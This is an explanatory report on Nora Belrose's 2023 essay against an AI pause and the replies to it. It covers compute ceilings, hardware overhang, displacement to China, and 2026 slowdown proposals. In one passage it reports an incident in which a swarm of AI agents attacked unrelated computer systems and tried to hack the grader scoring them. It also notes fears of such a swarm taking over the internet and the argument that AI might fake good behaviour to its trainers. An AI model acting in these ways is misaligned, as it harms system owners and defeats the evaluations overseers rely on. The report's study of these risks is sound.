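# Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" and the replies to it

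## What the essay argued and which pause it had in mind

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues against asking governments to halt the development of more capable AI systems. Belrose was then head of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained AI models) at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and studies open language models. The essay appeared on 16 September 2023 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members think advanced AI could end or permanently ruin human civilisation. Belrose also took that possibility seriously, and argued that a pause would make it more likely.

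The dispute had started six months earlier, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* recounts that the letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. About 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The laboratories did not pause, but the letter led people to seriously debate slowing AI as a policy, and Ben West, who helped to run the Forum, invited eleven of them to do so there. West (2023), in *Debate series*, based the format loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine whose contributors answer one another's essays. West did not expect consensus but hoped the debate would clarify the options.

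Besides Belrose, the participants included David Manheim of the research group ALTER, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holly Elmore, who was campaigning for a pause. Two contributors stayed anonymous, one of them a researcher at a major AI laboratory. Belrose's essay has 167 comments, the most of any entry in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* list, but Elmore's essay on taking AI safety to the public has a higher score.

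People used "pause" to mean different things that week. Stein-Perlman suggested in a comment under West's announcement that people who use the word for a government policy without defining it most likely mean a ban on training runs above some amount of computing power. In this report, an AI pause is any government-imposed halt or limit on training more capable systems, whether temporary or indefinite. Countries that enforce one are pause countries, and the rest are non-pause countries. The usual instrument is a compute ceiling, a legal limit on any one model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend.

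### Three harms, and a pause that governments might really adopt

Belrose predicted that a pause would do three kinds of harm. It would lower the quality of alignment research by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. It would raise the chance of a fast takeoff, a rapid and discontinuous rise in capability that leaves little time to correct mistakes. It would also push capabilities research underground or into countries with looser rules.

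The first two points share the idea that nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, so safety depends on a feedback loop in which people watch what an AI system does, choose a correction and apply it. Belrose argues that a pause deprives people of new models to learn from, and that when it ends, progress may jump ahead too quickly for the feedback loop to keep up. The worry about displacement is a more ordinary political one, that the people who keep building during a pause are likely to be those who care less about safety.

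The essay's argument concerns what Belrose called a realistic pause, the kind that existing governments would probably adopt if campaigners succeeded. The ideal pause, which one would impose by magic, is a binding treaty among all governments with some potential to develop powerful AI. Belrose thought such a treaty very unlikely because each country stands to gain economically and militarily by staying out, or by signing and cheating. Campaigners would also have to persuade every government that alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, possibly within three to ten years. Belrose expected AI to be far more useful than chemical weapons ever were, and so considered the race for the atomic bomb a better precedent than the ban on chemical weapons.

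Belrose therefore assumed that the pause would not be international and that capabilities would keep improving in non-pause countries, though somewhat more slowly. She also assumed that hardware research would continue, because neither the March letter nor the main proposal of the campaign group PauseAI covered it, and because graphics chips have so many other uses that restricting them would be politically difficult. Continued hardware research would create a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that becomes available during a pause and could feed much larger training runs afterwards. Belrose derived ten predicted effects from these two assumptions, ranging from illegal laboratories to conflict between states.

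The distinction between an ideal and a realistic pause is fair, because campaigners may not get the pause they ask for. Holden Karnofsky shared Belrose's worry. In *We're Not Ready*, published the following month, Karnofsky feared that advocacy might produce a "partial pause" that bound only some countries, or that stopped large training runs while hardware and algorithms kept improving. Karnofsky also thought that training even slightly bigger models added to the risk, so someone can fear a botched pause without being complacent about AI.

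It is less clear whether the realistic pause is consistent as a forecast. Gideon Futerman, a commenter on the essay, argued that it combines two incompatible views of how governments see AI. Governments that leave hardware unregulated must regard AI as an important but fairly normal technology. But if the same governments risk war with countries that break the pause, they must regard it as a threat to national survival, and it is then odd that they never restricted chips. Futerman allowed that each prediction may be plausible by itself, but not all of them together. That seems right, and it leaves Belrose with a list of separate hazards, which is a weaker argument than a single expected course of events.

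### The global pause and the risk of tyranny

Belrose also argued against a global pause, briefly in the essay and at more length in the comments, since showing that a partial pause backfires would not rule out a global one that was both possible and good. If governments did manage to establish a worldwide moratorium, Belrose argued, the authority needed to enforce it would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which Belrose considered an existential catastrophe in itself. The essay left the supporting argument to entries by Barnett and Quintin Pope, and Belrose later described the essay and Barnett's as parts of one case.

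Belrose argues that a pause lasting decades would need something like a world police. Computing gets cheaper every year and training methods get more efficient, so building a dangerous system takes less and less equipment. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enormous data centres but eventually have to watch ordinary computers in every country, including countries that never agreed to the pause. Any state that abandoned the pause could become very rich.

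On 21 September, in an exchange with Manheim, Belrose roughly estimated a 30–40% chance of tyranny if a global pause worked, and only a 1–2% risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. She therefore gave tyranny the most weight in assessing an enforced global pause, followed by the added risk of a fast takeoff and then the possible benefit to alignment research.

These figures are almost enough to decide whether a global pause is worthwhile. If tyranny and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, then, ignoring other effects, a pause makes sense only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. With Belrose's numbers, the added chance of tyranny is 15 to 40 times the chance of an AI catastrophe without a pause, so even a pause that removed all of the AI risk would fall far short. Aaron Scher, another commenter, put the chance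 of doom nearer 40%, and on that estimate a fully effective pause would roughly break even.

Belrose called the 30–40% figure for tyranny a ballpark and gave no calculation for it. Manheim objected that a pause "working" could mean either a new supranational body with military powers or a standard treaty with inspections by several parties. Belrose gave the ordinary treaty some probability but thought global governance would very likely be necessary, and expected tyranny to come mainly from that. Manheim's counterexample was nuclear weapons, which treaties have mostly contained without producing a world dictatorship. This precedent weakens the case for the 30–40% figure, but only partly, because a bomb programme needs rare materials and large plants, while the tyranny argument depends on AI training becoming cheap.

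Belrose gives more support for the 1–2% figure. It is based partly on the white box argument, that neural networks are easier to align than brains because developers can read and change every internal value. It is also based on Belrose's rejection of the counting argument, a popular reason for expecting AI systems to deceive their trainers. According to the counting argument, far more possible goals would lead an AI to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely, so training is more likely to produce faking. In later comments on the Forum, Belrose still maintained that this argument fails because there is no reason to treat all those possible goals as equally probable.

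Stein-Perlman pointed out a tension between such optimism and opposing a pause. Belrose had explained that if alignment is likely to go well, a pause is less useful and its side effects matter more. Stein-Perlman answered that the damage a pause does to alignment would then matter less too. The position is consistent only if the optimism depends on smooth progress, as Stein-Perlman suggested it might. Belrose does write that nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, so the 1–2% is best read as an estimate for a world in which AI development stays gradual.

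### Was anyone proposing this pause?

Manheim's main complaint, the day after publication, was that the essay attacked a straw man, because nobody in the debate wanted a temporary pause by a handful of countries. Manheim quoted several of the debate's essays as evidence and allowed that Bensinger might be an exception, though Bensinger's ideal was a full stop. Manheim wanted national governments to start monitoring computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international regime. The plan included early limits on the most dangerous models, leading up to a global moratorium.

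Belrose replied that a stop-gap is temporary by definition, and that calling a measure a step towards a global pause does not bring one about. If too few countries joined, the coalition would either go ahead without the others or give up. Manheim asked whether the objection was that international limits are impossible or that they are undesirable, and Belrose answered that it was both. Belrose called this opposition "disjunctive", and on 19 September added a note at the top of the essay saying that a global pause that achieves its advocates' aims is unlikely, and would be harmful on balance if it came about.

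Manheim was right about what the participants wanted, since none of them defended a six-month halt alone, which is what the March letter had requested. By the time the blogger Scott Alexander closed the series with a summary on 10 October, several other distinct proposals had emerged. One was to pause just before dangerous systems arrive, for as long as the leading developers' head start allows. Another, close to Manheim's plan, was to pause until there is a regulator that can examine new models. The most drastic was to stop altogether. Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire applies most directly to a halt that some countries adopt and later lift, while the tyranny argument applies most directly to a lasting worldwide stop.

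But Belrose was predicting where advocacy would lead, and good intentions do not refute a prediction. Manheim needed a reason to think that a failed attempt at a global agreement would do little harm, and gave one in the thread: treaties often fall short, but it is hard to name any that backfired. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, did not prevent war but in Manheim's view still led to a huge change. Campaigners can also ask for a pause that takes effect only if others join. At a later march in San Francisco that Sloan joined, the protesters asked the head of every major AI laboratory to commit to a pause if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. A laboratory that makes this promise does not have to stop alone, which removes much of the danger that Belrose saw in moving first, though it does not solve the problem of verification.

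### The burden of proof

Belrose's essay starts from the premise that governments do not pause most new technologies, so the burden of proof lies on those who want to pause AI, and they should ask for a pause only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks. Several readers did not accept this. Elmore replied that Belrose "could have stopped here", because this was where they disagreed. Yonatan Cale pointed out that the premise depends on what AI is compared to. People do not usually ban the writing of computer programs, which would put the burden on those who want a pause, but they also do not usually bring beings more intelligent than themselves into the world, which would put it on those who oppose one.

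Florian Habermacher called the inference invalid. He argued that a pause is worth supporting if its expected benefits even slightly outweigh its expected drawbacks. Governments have rarely paused a technology, but he thought this might only be because they had made mistakes, or because few technologies had such a large possible downside.

Barnett defended the premise with a thought experiment. A national leader is considering whether to censor a professor whose views are worthless, and an adviser finds that censorship would have a slight net benefit. Barnett argued that the leader should still refuse, because such analyses leave things out and the general rule against censorship is more trustworthy than one narrow result. A rule against banning technologies because of abstract arguments, Barnett thought, deserved similar respect. Habermacher replied that a hunter who thinks a gun is 51% likely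 to shoot its owner and 49% likely to hit the tiger should plainly put it down. Barnett thought this was a poor comparison because there is no standing presumption in favour of firing the gun, whereas forcing everyone to obey a new rule always needs a justification.

Habermacher and Barnett ended up closer than they first seemed. Habermacher accepted that estimates can be biased against new technology, but wanted to correct the bias within the estimate, with wider margins of uncertainty, and then compare the two sides evenly. Barnett doubted that anyone can do this reliably. Barnett has the stronger argument there, but a presumption in favor of new technology still has to suit AI, and a reply on LessWrong, a longstanding forum for discussing AI risk, shows why it may not. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had republished Belrose's essay as a guest post, and one commenter there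 objected that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so any significant risk from AI is enough to overturn the presumption. Belrose's own estimate of 1–2% is low compared with others in the thread, but it is still far higher than the figure for bicycles, which Barnett had used as an example.

Campaigners have since built the opposite presumption into their demands. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, nobody should develop superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public supports it. The statement, from October 2025, sets no end date. Its sponsors reported that 64% of the people they polled agreed, while 5% supported the status quo. The other view also still has supporters. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI to pausing electricity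 in 1880, and argues that if AI comes to drive most economic growth, an exception for AI is no longer a small one.

### What Belrose would support instead

Stein-Perlman suspected that the details about overhang were not Belrose's real objection, and asked which other measures Belrose would accept. Belrose favoured regulation triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities, and the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers liable for harms linked to runaway AI self-improvement. Both seemed to Belrose to be well targeted and to have few side effects. Belrose might also accept American efforts to slow AI development in other states, depending on the details. Belrose mostly disagreed with Stein-Perlman about secrecy. Despite reservations about misuse, Belrose leaned towards letting laboratories publish their research and their models' weights, partly because spreading capabilities widely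 makes it less likely that one system gets far ahead of all others. Belrose called slowing AI in general "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium, since the overhang would be less acute.

Support for capability tests brings Belrose closer to some pause advocates than the essay's title suggests. A commenter named Otto, writing under West's announcement, asked what should happen when a test finds a dangerous capability. Somebody would then have to stop, so the choice between tests and a pause is largely about timing. Otto doubted that laboratories, legislators and foreign governments could organise a halt at the last moment. Tom McGrath replied that each round of testing yields evidence about how close the danger is, which could persuade sceptics, including McGrath. This is a real advantage over a ceiling fixed in advance, but a country that halts a model after a failed test still has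 competitors abroad while the halt lasts, just as it would under a pause.

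## Would a pause move development to less careful developers?

Belrose expected ten things to follow if one or more Western countries paused AI development:

1. Illegal laboratories form inside pause countries and rent training hardware in non-pause countries to avoid detection.
2. The least safety-conscious researchers join laboratories based in non-pause countries, often without leaving home.
3. Non-pause governments promote AI investment and research to get ahead while they can.
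4. Safety research needs government approval, which slows it down.
5. Legal laboratories exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.
6. Enforcement gets harder as training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller.
7. The question of when to lift the pause becomes a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research.
8. Pause and non-pause countries grow hostile, and pause countries are tempted to go to war before the others get too far.
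9. Pause countries quarrel over when to end the pause, possibly violently.
10. Progress in non-pause countries sets a deadline for ending the pause, so it ends abruptly.

Most of these arguments concern displacement, the movement of AI development to people the pause would not cover. The argument holds only if work would move and the people who took it over would be less careful. Belrose treats these two claims together, but each needs its own evidence.

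### The routes out of a pause

An illegal laboratory could keep its staff in a country with a pause and train its models over the internet on chips elsewhere, so inspectors at home would find only an office and some laptops. Such a laboratory would probably be less careful, because a group willing to break a safety law is unlikely to spend much on safety, and it cannot invite outside testers without revealing itself. Researchers who move abroad may also be less careful on average, since those most impatient with restrictions have the most reason to leave. But others would leave for the salary or because they thought the pause was a mistake, and neither motive is much evidence of how carefully they would work.

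Zach Stein-Perlman answered the predictions one by one in a comment under Belrose's essay. Stein-Perlman thought evasion was not inevitable if the compute ceiling was reasonably high. On emigration, Stein-Perlman said that American rules on training runs might apply well beyond American borders, and had the impression that the United States could forbid its nationals to work for foreign companies. Such a ban would cover an American working remotely from California, but not a foreign researcher who went home.

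Belrose writes that rival governments would also be less safety-conscious, but a government might stay out of a pause for other reasons, such as distrust of the other side's inspectors or a pressing need for economic growth. Stein-Perlman agreed that losing the American lead would be a major drawback, and wanted a milder pause, combined with export controls, to prevent it. Stein-Perlman also expected other countries to slow down somewhat when the United States did, because much of their progress comes from American research and models.

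Belrose gave the example of a loophole in a rule based on parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Developers could build a model that has fewer parameters than GPT-4 but uses them more efficiently. Stein-Perlman expected regulators to count training compute instead, which is harder to game. That would close this loophole, but algorithmic progress would still let developers get more capability out of the permitted compute. This is a weaker case of displacement than the others because it would mostly change what laboratories operating legally work on.

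The prediction of hostility rests partly on a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Stein-Perlman thought it would be somewhat good for an alliance of liberal countries to impose its will on defectors, but found violence among the pause countries implausible. Even without a war, if development moved to non-pause countries, hostility would make them less likely to receive or trust any safety research the pause produced.

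### High ceilings and low ceilings

Stein-Perlman mainly argued that these harms count against low ceilings on training compute. Suppose that without a pause, powerful AI would arrive in 2030 through a training run of 1e30 FLOP, about 50,000 times GPT-4's training compute. A ceiling of 1e23 FLOP would be 200 times lower than GPT-4's compute. A ceiling of 1e28 FLOP would be 500 times higher than GPT-4's, but still 100 times lower than the dangerous run.

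Far more people could break a ceiling of 1e23 operations than one of 1e28. An Nvidia H100, a leading training chip in 2023, performs very roughly 4e14 useful operations per second, so a hundred of them could reach 1e23 in a month. Reaching 1e28 would take ten million chips running for a month, or about 800,000 running for a year. A small company can rent a hundred chips unnoticed, but 800,000 would be hard to hide. The higher ceiling also keeps most research legal, so fewer people have a reason to leave, and rival governments have no gap to exploit until models approach the limit. Powerful AI would still come once better algorithms and more computing power for running models made up for the smaller training runs.

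Nobody knows how much compute powerful AI will need, so Stein-Perlman suggested a ceiling that would start at around 1e26 in 2023 and double every year. It would reach 1e28 after about 6.6 years, in the spring of 2030, but would not reach 1e30 until about the start of 2037. Better algorithms would shorten that delay. If they halved the compute needed for powerful AI every year from 2030 while the ceiling kept doubling, the hundredfold gap between 1e28 and 1e30 would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about 3.3 years.

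A rising ceiling also largely addresses the worry about cheaper hardware. Belrose expected the computing power that a given sum buys to double every 2.5 years. At that rate, the cost of exceeding a fixed ceiling would halve every 2.5 years, but if the ceiling doubled every year, the cost would rise by about 50% a year. Fewer developers could then afford to exceed it, so inspectors would have fewer to watch as time went on.

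The reply is a good one, but the ceilings that are easiest to enforce are also the most likely to be too high. If powerful AI turned out to need only 1e27 FLOP, a ceiling of 1e28 would not pause its development.

Gerald Monroe, another commenter, said a developer could get around even a well-chosen ceiling by training a hundred specialised models at 1e28 FLOP each and connecting them in one data centre. The combined system would have used 1e30 FLOP without any illegal training run. Monroe drew the idea from the human brain, which consists of specialised modules. It is uncertain whether a hundred smaller models would match one large one, but regulators could not rule it out. Greg Colbourn suggested limiting each developer to perhaps one run a year near the ceiling, with full financial audits to expose shell companies. Monroe replied that governments would not audit themselves, and that the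 United States would overlook its secret national laboratories and China would check nothing.

The commenter MilesTS replied that a treaty could give international inspectors full access, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has at nuclear sites. Inspectors could sample the training data several times a day, or chip makers could build controls into the hardware. If a country expelled the inspectors, others would assume the worst and respond with sanctions or threats. These measures address Monroe's point about self-policing, but only for countries that have signed the treaty.

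### Precedents for an international ban

Monroe doubted that the important ones would sign. Monroe claimed that nobody in the last 150 years had effectively banned a technology that was very powerful, useful in the short term, and either profitable or militarily valuable. Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one could find a counterexample.

David Manheim named two useful technologies that governments had acted against. They banned CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and aerosols, although industry relied on them and had to switch to more expensive substitutes. They also condemned human cloning in a United Nations declaration, despite its medical promise. Manheim admitted that neither example was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Manheim had also cited the nuclear treaties, and doubted that people thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty plausible when diplomats first proposed it. Monroe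 replied that the great powers accepted limits only after building enormous arsenals, and that making the bomb expensive for poorer countries is different from giving it up.

Monroe has the stronger argument about a complete ban. CFCs had substitutes, cloning gave no army an advantage, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons. But Manheim wanted only a moratorium on systems that nobody had shown to be safe. The nuclear treaties are a fair precedent for that, but they worked by letting the leading states keep what they had, and a country in second place has less reason to sign such a deal.

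Gideon Futerman's objection that the ten predictions assume incompatible worlds also applies to the question of where the work could go. If the United States or China treated a pause as vital to its security, Futerman argued, countries under its influence would not be free to host the developers it had driven out. It would apply economic and diplomatic pressure long before going to war, and only states that considered AI supremely important would resist. If governments cared less about AI, work could move to many more places. The serious version of the displacement argument is therefore mostly about China. Stein-Perlman reached a similar view and thought much depended on how long China would need to catch up and how much other countries could slow it.

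### How quickly China could take over

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's AI Index for a performance gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. It also quotes an analysis in which the bank JPMorgan judged that the United States still led, but that free-to-download models released that summer by the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai had come close to the American frontier.

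Neither assessment measures the gap in months, but it seems small enough that the United States would probably lose its lead if it paused for a year and China did not slow down too. The true lead may be larger, because American laboratories may have stronger unreleased models. American export controls have also restricted Chinese developers' access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022.

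Chinese developers have come this close despite the controls, which suggests that following is easier than leading. They can read American research and study American models, and Qi reports that American companies also accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones could probably match them soon, but would then have to advance without new American work to learn from and with limited access to the best chips. The small gap therefore suggests that the United States would lose its lead in a pause, but it is a poor guide to how fast China would advance after that. Belrose predicts that rival governments would invest more, which could speed up China's progress, but nobody has tested that prediction.

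Export controls already provide a partial test of whether work moves around restrictions. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington in September 2026 to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to use remote access. The request shows that a leading developer takes both routes seriously, but it doesn't show how much computing power passes through them.

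### Whether the new developers would be less careful

The premise that other developers would be less careful has weaker support. The developers whom an American pause would restrain have had serious failures too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

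Chinese developers do not all ignore safety either. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits set in advance. A promise is weak evidence of what a company does, however. Z.ai and Moonshot also publish the weights of leading models, and once weights are published, the developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model. Many people would call that careless, but Belrose leaned towards open publication and could not easily cite it as evidence that these developers are less careful.

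One company's promise and a few American incidents show that Belrose's premise needs a separate argument when the work goes to an established foreign company instead of an illegal laboratory, but they do not establish which country's laboratories are safer. Amodei wants to keep China behind for a different reason, which is that authoritarian states should not be the first to build powerful AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

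### The call to slow down in September 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is an attempt to slow AI development without moving it to less careful developers. He gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the incident with OpenAI's agents showed what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

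The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, to check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and believed it could preserve the American lead. The plan is therefore milder than an AI pause, and close to the general slowing that Belrose had called more reasonable than a moratorium.

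Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed the same day. Altman said that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk's full reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). The American government was less receptive. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable but also stay ahead of China. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the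 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua, whom Qi quotes, predicted that no company would really slow down, since each wanted only the others to do so. State media chose which commentators to quote, but Xiang's objection is serious. Export controls help to prevent displacement, but they also give China a reason to refuse the agreement that would prevent it too.

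Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development and offer restraint in exchange for a mutual slowdown. On this view, chip controls are something to bargain with, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wanted in November to keep them firmly in place while pursuing coordination. By then, the two governments had taken a small step towards cooperation, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

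In the same November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By 7 December he was willing to support a pause, but only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Amodei thus shares Belrose's objection to a pause by the United States alone, but not her view that a successful global pause would do more harm than good.

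## Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Belrose's second main argument is that capability would jump when a pause ended. She assumes that AI improves gradually if governments leave it alone. During a pause, chips would keep getting better, but laboratories would not be allowed to use them to train bigger models. Rivals abroad would catch up, so the pausing countries would lift the ban in a hurry. Laboratories would then put all the new computing power into training at once, causing a fast takeoff.

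Belrose gave two reasons for expecting gradual progress. The capabilities of a neural network follow a power law in training compute, so developers have to keep multiplying the compute to get similar gains. A re-analysis with better measures also found smooth growth in the abilities that some researchers had said language models acquire suddenly. Belrose thought lifting a pause in stages would only soften the problem, because the compute that laboratories could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

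Belrose argues only that a pause would create a hardware overhang. Commenters added an algorithmic overhang, meaning better training methods that researchers find during the pause and apply to large models afterwards. Better chips also strengthen existing models by letting them work longer on each question. But Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in a comment that people would get that benefit during the pause, so it would add little to any jump when the pause ended.

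### How much computing power would build up

Belrose uses the growth rate from 2006 to 2021, when computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 16 in ten years (four doublings) and 256 in twenty, so the essay's figures are right. But even a three-year pause, six times the minimum the March 2023 letter called for, gives a factor of only about 2.3.

These factors are small compared with the growth that laboratories achieve without a pause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 2.3 in about six months and 16 in 21 months. By Belrose's own figures, a ten-year pause would therefore accumulate less than two years of ordinary growth. GPT-4 took roughly 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, so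 a factor of 16 would not be enough for another step of that size.

Belrose's figures are low because they hold spending constant. At her rate, cheaper computing contributes a factor of only about 1.3 to the fivefold yearly growth. Most of the rest came from laboratories using more chips for longer. Chip sales reflect higher spending as well as better chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued through a three-year pause, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 16-fold.

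A commenter on LessWrong estimated that a three-year pause would be followed by a jump of a factor of about 32,000. The commenter was replying to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay that doubts there would be much of a jump. The estimate assumes three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as fast as the last, which gives a factor of 64. It also assumes that algorithms would improve by at least another factor of 64, and that the largest developers would double their spending every year, which adds a factor of 8.

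| What grows during a three-year pause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 2.3 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, doubling every nine months | 16 |
| For comparison: frontier training compute without a pause, at fivefold a year | 125 |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms multiplied together (the LessWrong commenter) | 32,768 |

The commenter's estimate is too high. Nvidia's card generations have been about two years apart, so three generations would take about six years. The estimate also implies that hardware and spending alone would increase computing power by a factor of 512, four times the growth that laboratories would have managed without a pause. A pause can hardly leave them with more computing power than they would otherwise have had.

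That leaves a range from about 2, if budgets stay flat, to about 125, if the industry grows during the pause as it would have without one and then puts everything it has gained into training. Both figures exclude any gain from algorithms.

### Would laboratories catch up?

The size of any jump also depends on how quickly laboratories could use the extra computing power. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes for overhang*, describes two models. In the first, progress jumps because a laboratory that has paused catches up with an underlying curve of progress as soon as it is allowed to train again. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause makes everything two years late. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, and suggests a thought experiment: if someone had trained a model with GPT-4's compute in 2018, how much weaker than GPT-4 would it have been?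 If it would have been much weaker, laboratories need both computing power and the knowledge they gain by building the models in between.

Several feedback loops make a full catch-up less likely. New models bring in revenue, attract investment and talent, produce data and help with research, and a pause interrupts all of this. In a comment on Belrose's essay, Stein-Perlman also asked why nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on a training run, and guessed that returns fall sharply once a run is more than about a hundred times larger than established models. Companies have since spent far more on computing overall. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But the company reached that level over three years, with a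 series of models along the way, so its growth is weak evidence about whether a laboratory could skip the intermediate steps.

A jump also requires the pause to end. If a compute ceiling lasts until powerful AI arrives by other routes, laboratories never get to use the stored capacity for training. Stein-Perlman concluded that overhang doesn't matter under a stable ceiling that nobody can evade. Greg Colbourn thought any serious pause would be indefinite, with governments lifting it only after a global consensus that alignment was solved. He asked when a treaty or moratorium had ever had a fixed expiry date. One example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped most battleship building for ten years and ran until the end of 1936.

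### The deadline set by foreign progress

Belrose expects an abrupt end mainly because of competition from abroad, but she notes in a footnote that the deadline depends partly on whether pause countries share their safety research and whether developers elsewhere would use it. If they did, being overtaken would be less dangerous. Stein-Perlman lists other ways a ceiling could end suddenly, such as a court ruling or an expiry date that nobody extends, and sees them as another reason to prefer a rising ceiling.

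The deadline is plausible, but it also gives less reason to fear a jump. If foreign laboratories have nearly caught up, they have trained the intermediate models, and the world has had time to learn from them. When a laboratory in a paused country then returns to the frontier, its own systems improve greatly, but the most capable system in the world improves much less. A jump would be dangerous only if the returning laboratories went well past their rivals. American laboratories might have the computing power to do that, since by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's count in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The worst case for Belrose's argument is therefore a pause in the country with the most chips that ends because a country with far fewer has caught up.

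### Would hardware keep improving during a pause?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* was written in August 2023, a month before Belrose's essay appeared, but published only later. It disputes the assumption that everything except training carries on as before during a pause. More capable models need chips, algorithms, software for large training runs and skilled people working in one place. A pause reduces demand for all of these, so companies would invest less in chip research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so companies could not catch up all at once by spending more when the pause ended.

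The author also considers a case in which the last stretch before superintelligence would take about two years without a pause. A pause followed by a jump would leave less time with advanced models only if laboratories then covered that stretch much faster, in months or perhaps a year. The author thinks this is unlikely and cites the chip shortage at the time as evidence that the industry could not expand suddenly.

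Commenters drew the opposite conclusion from the chip shortage. They argued that if a lack of chips was limiting laboratories, three years of extra chips would make progress spike. Nvidia would still have customers during a pause, because it also sells graphics cards for games and demand for running existing models would keep growing. One commenter expected existing commitments to sustain hardware research for the first few years, and thought a pause would have to last at least five years to put people off the field. Another accepted that Belrose's argument would hold for a complete halt to AI research, but considered such a halt unrealistic. This commenter estimated that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if governments capped only the largest training runs.

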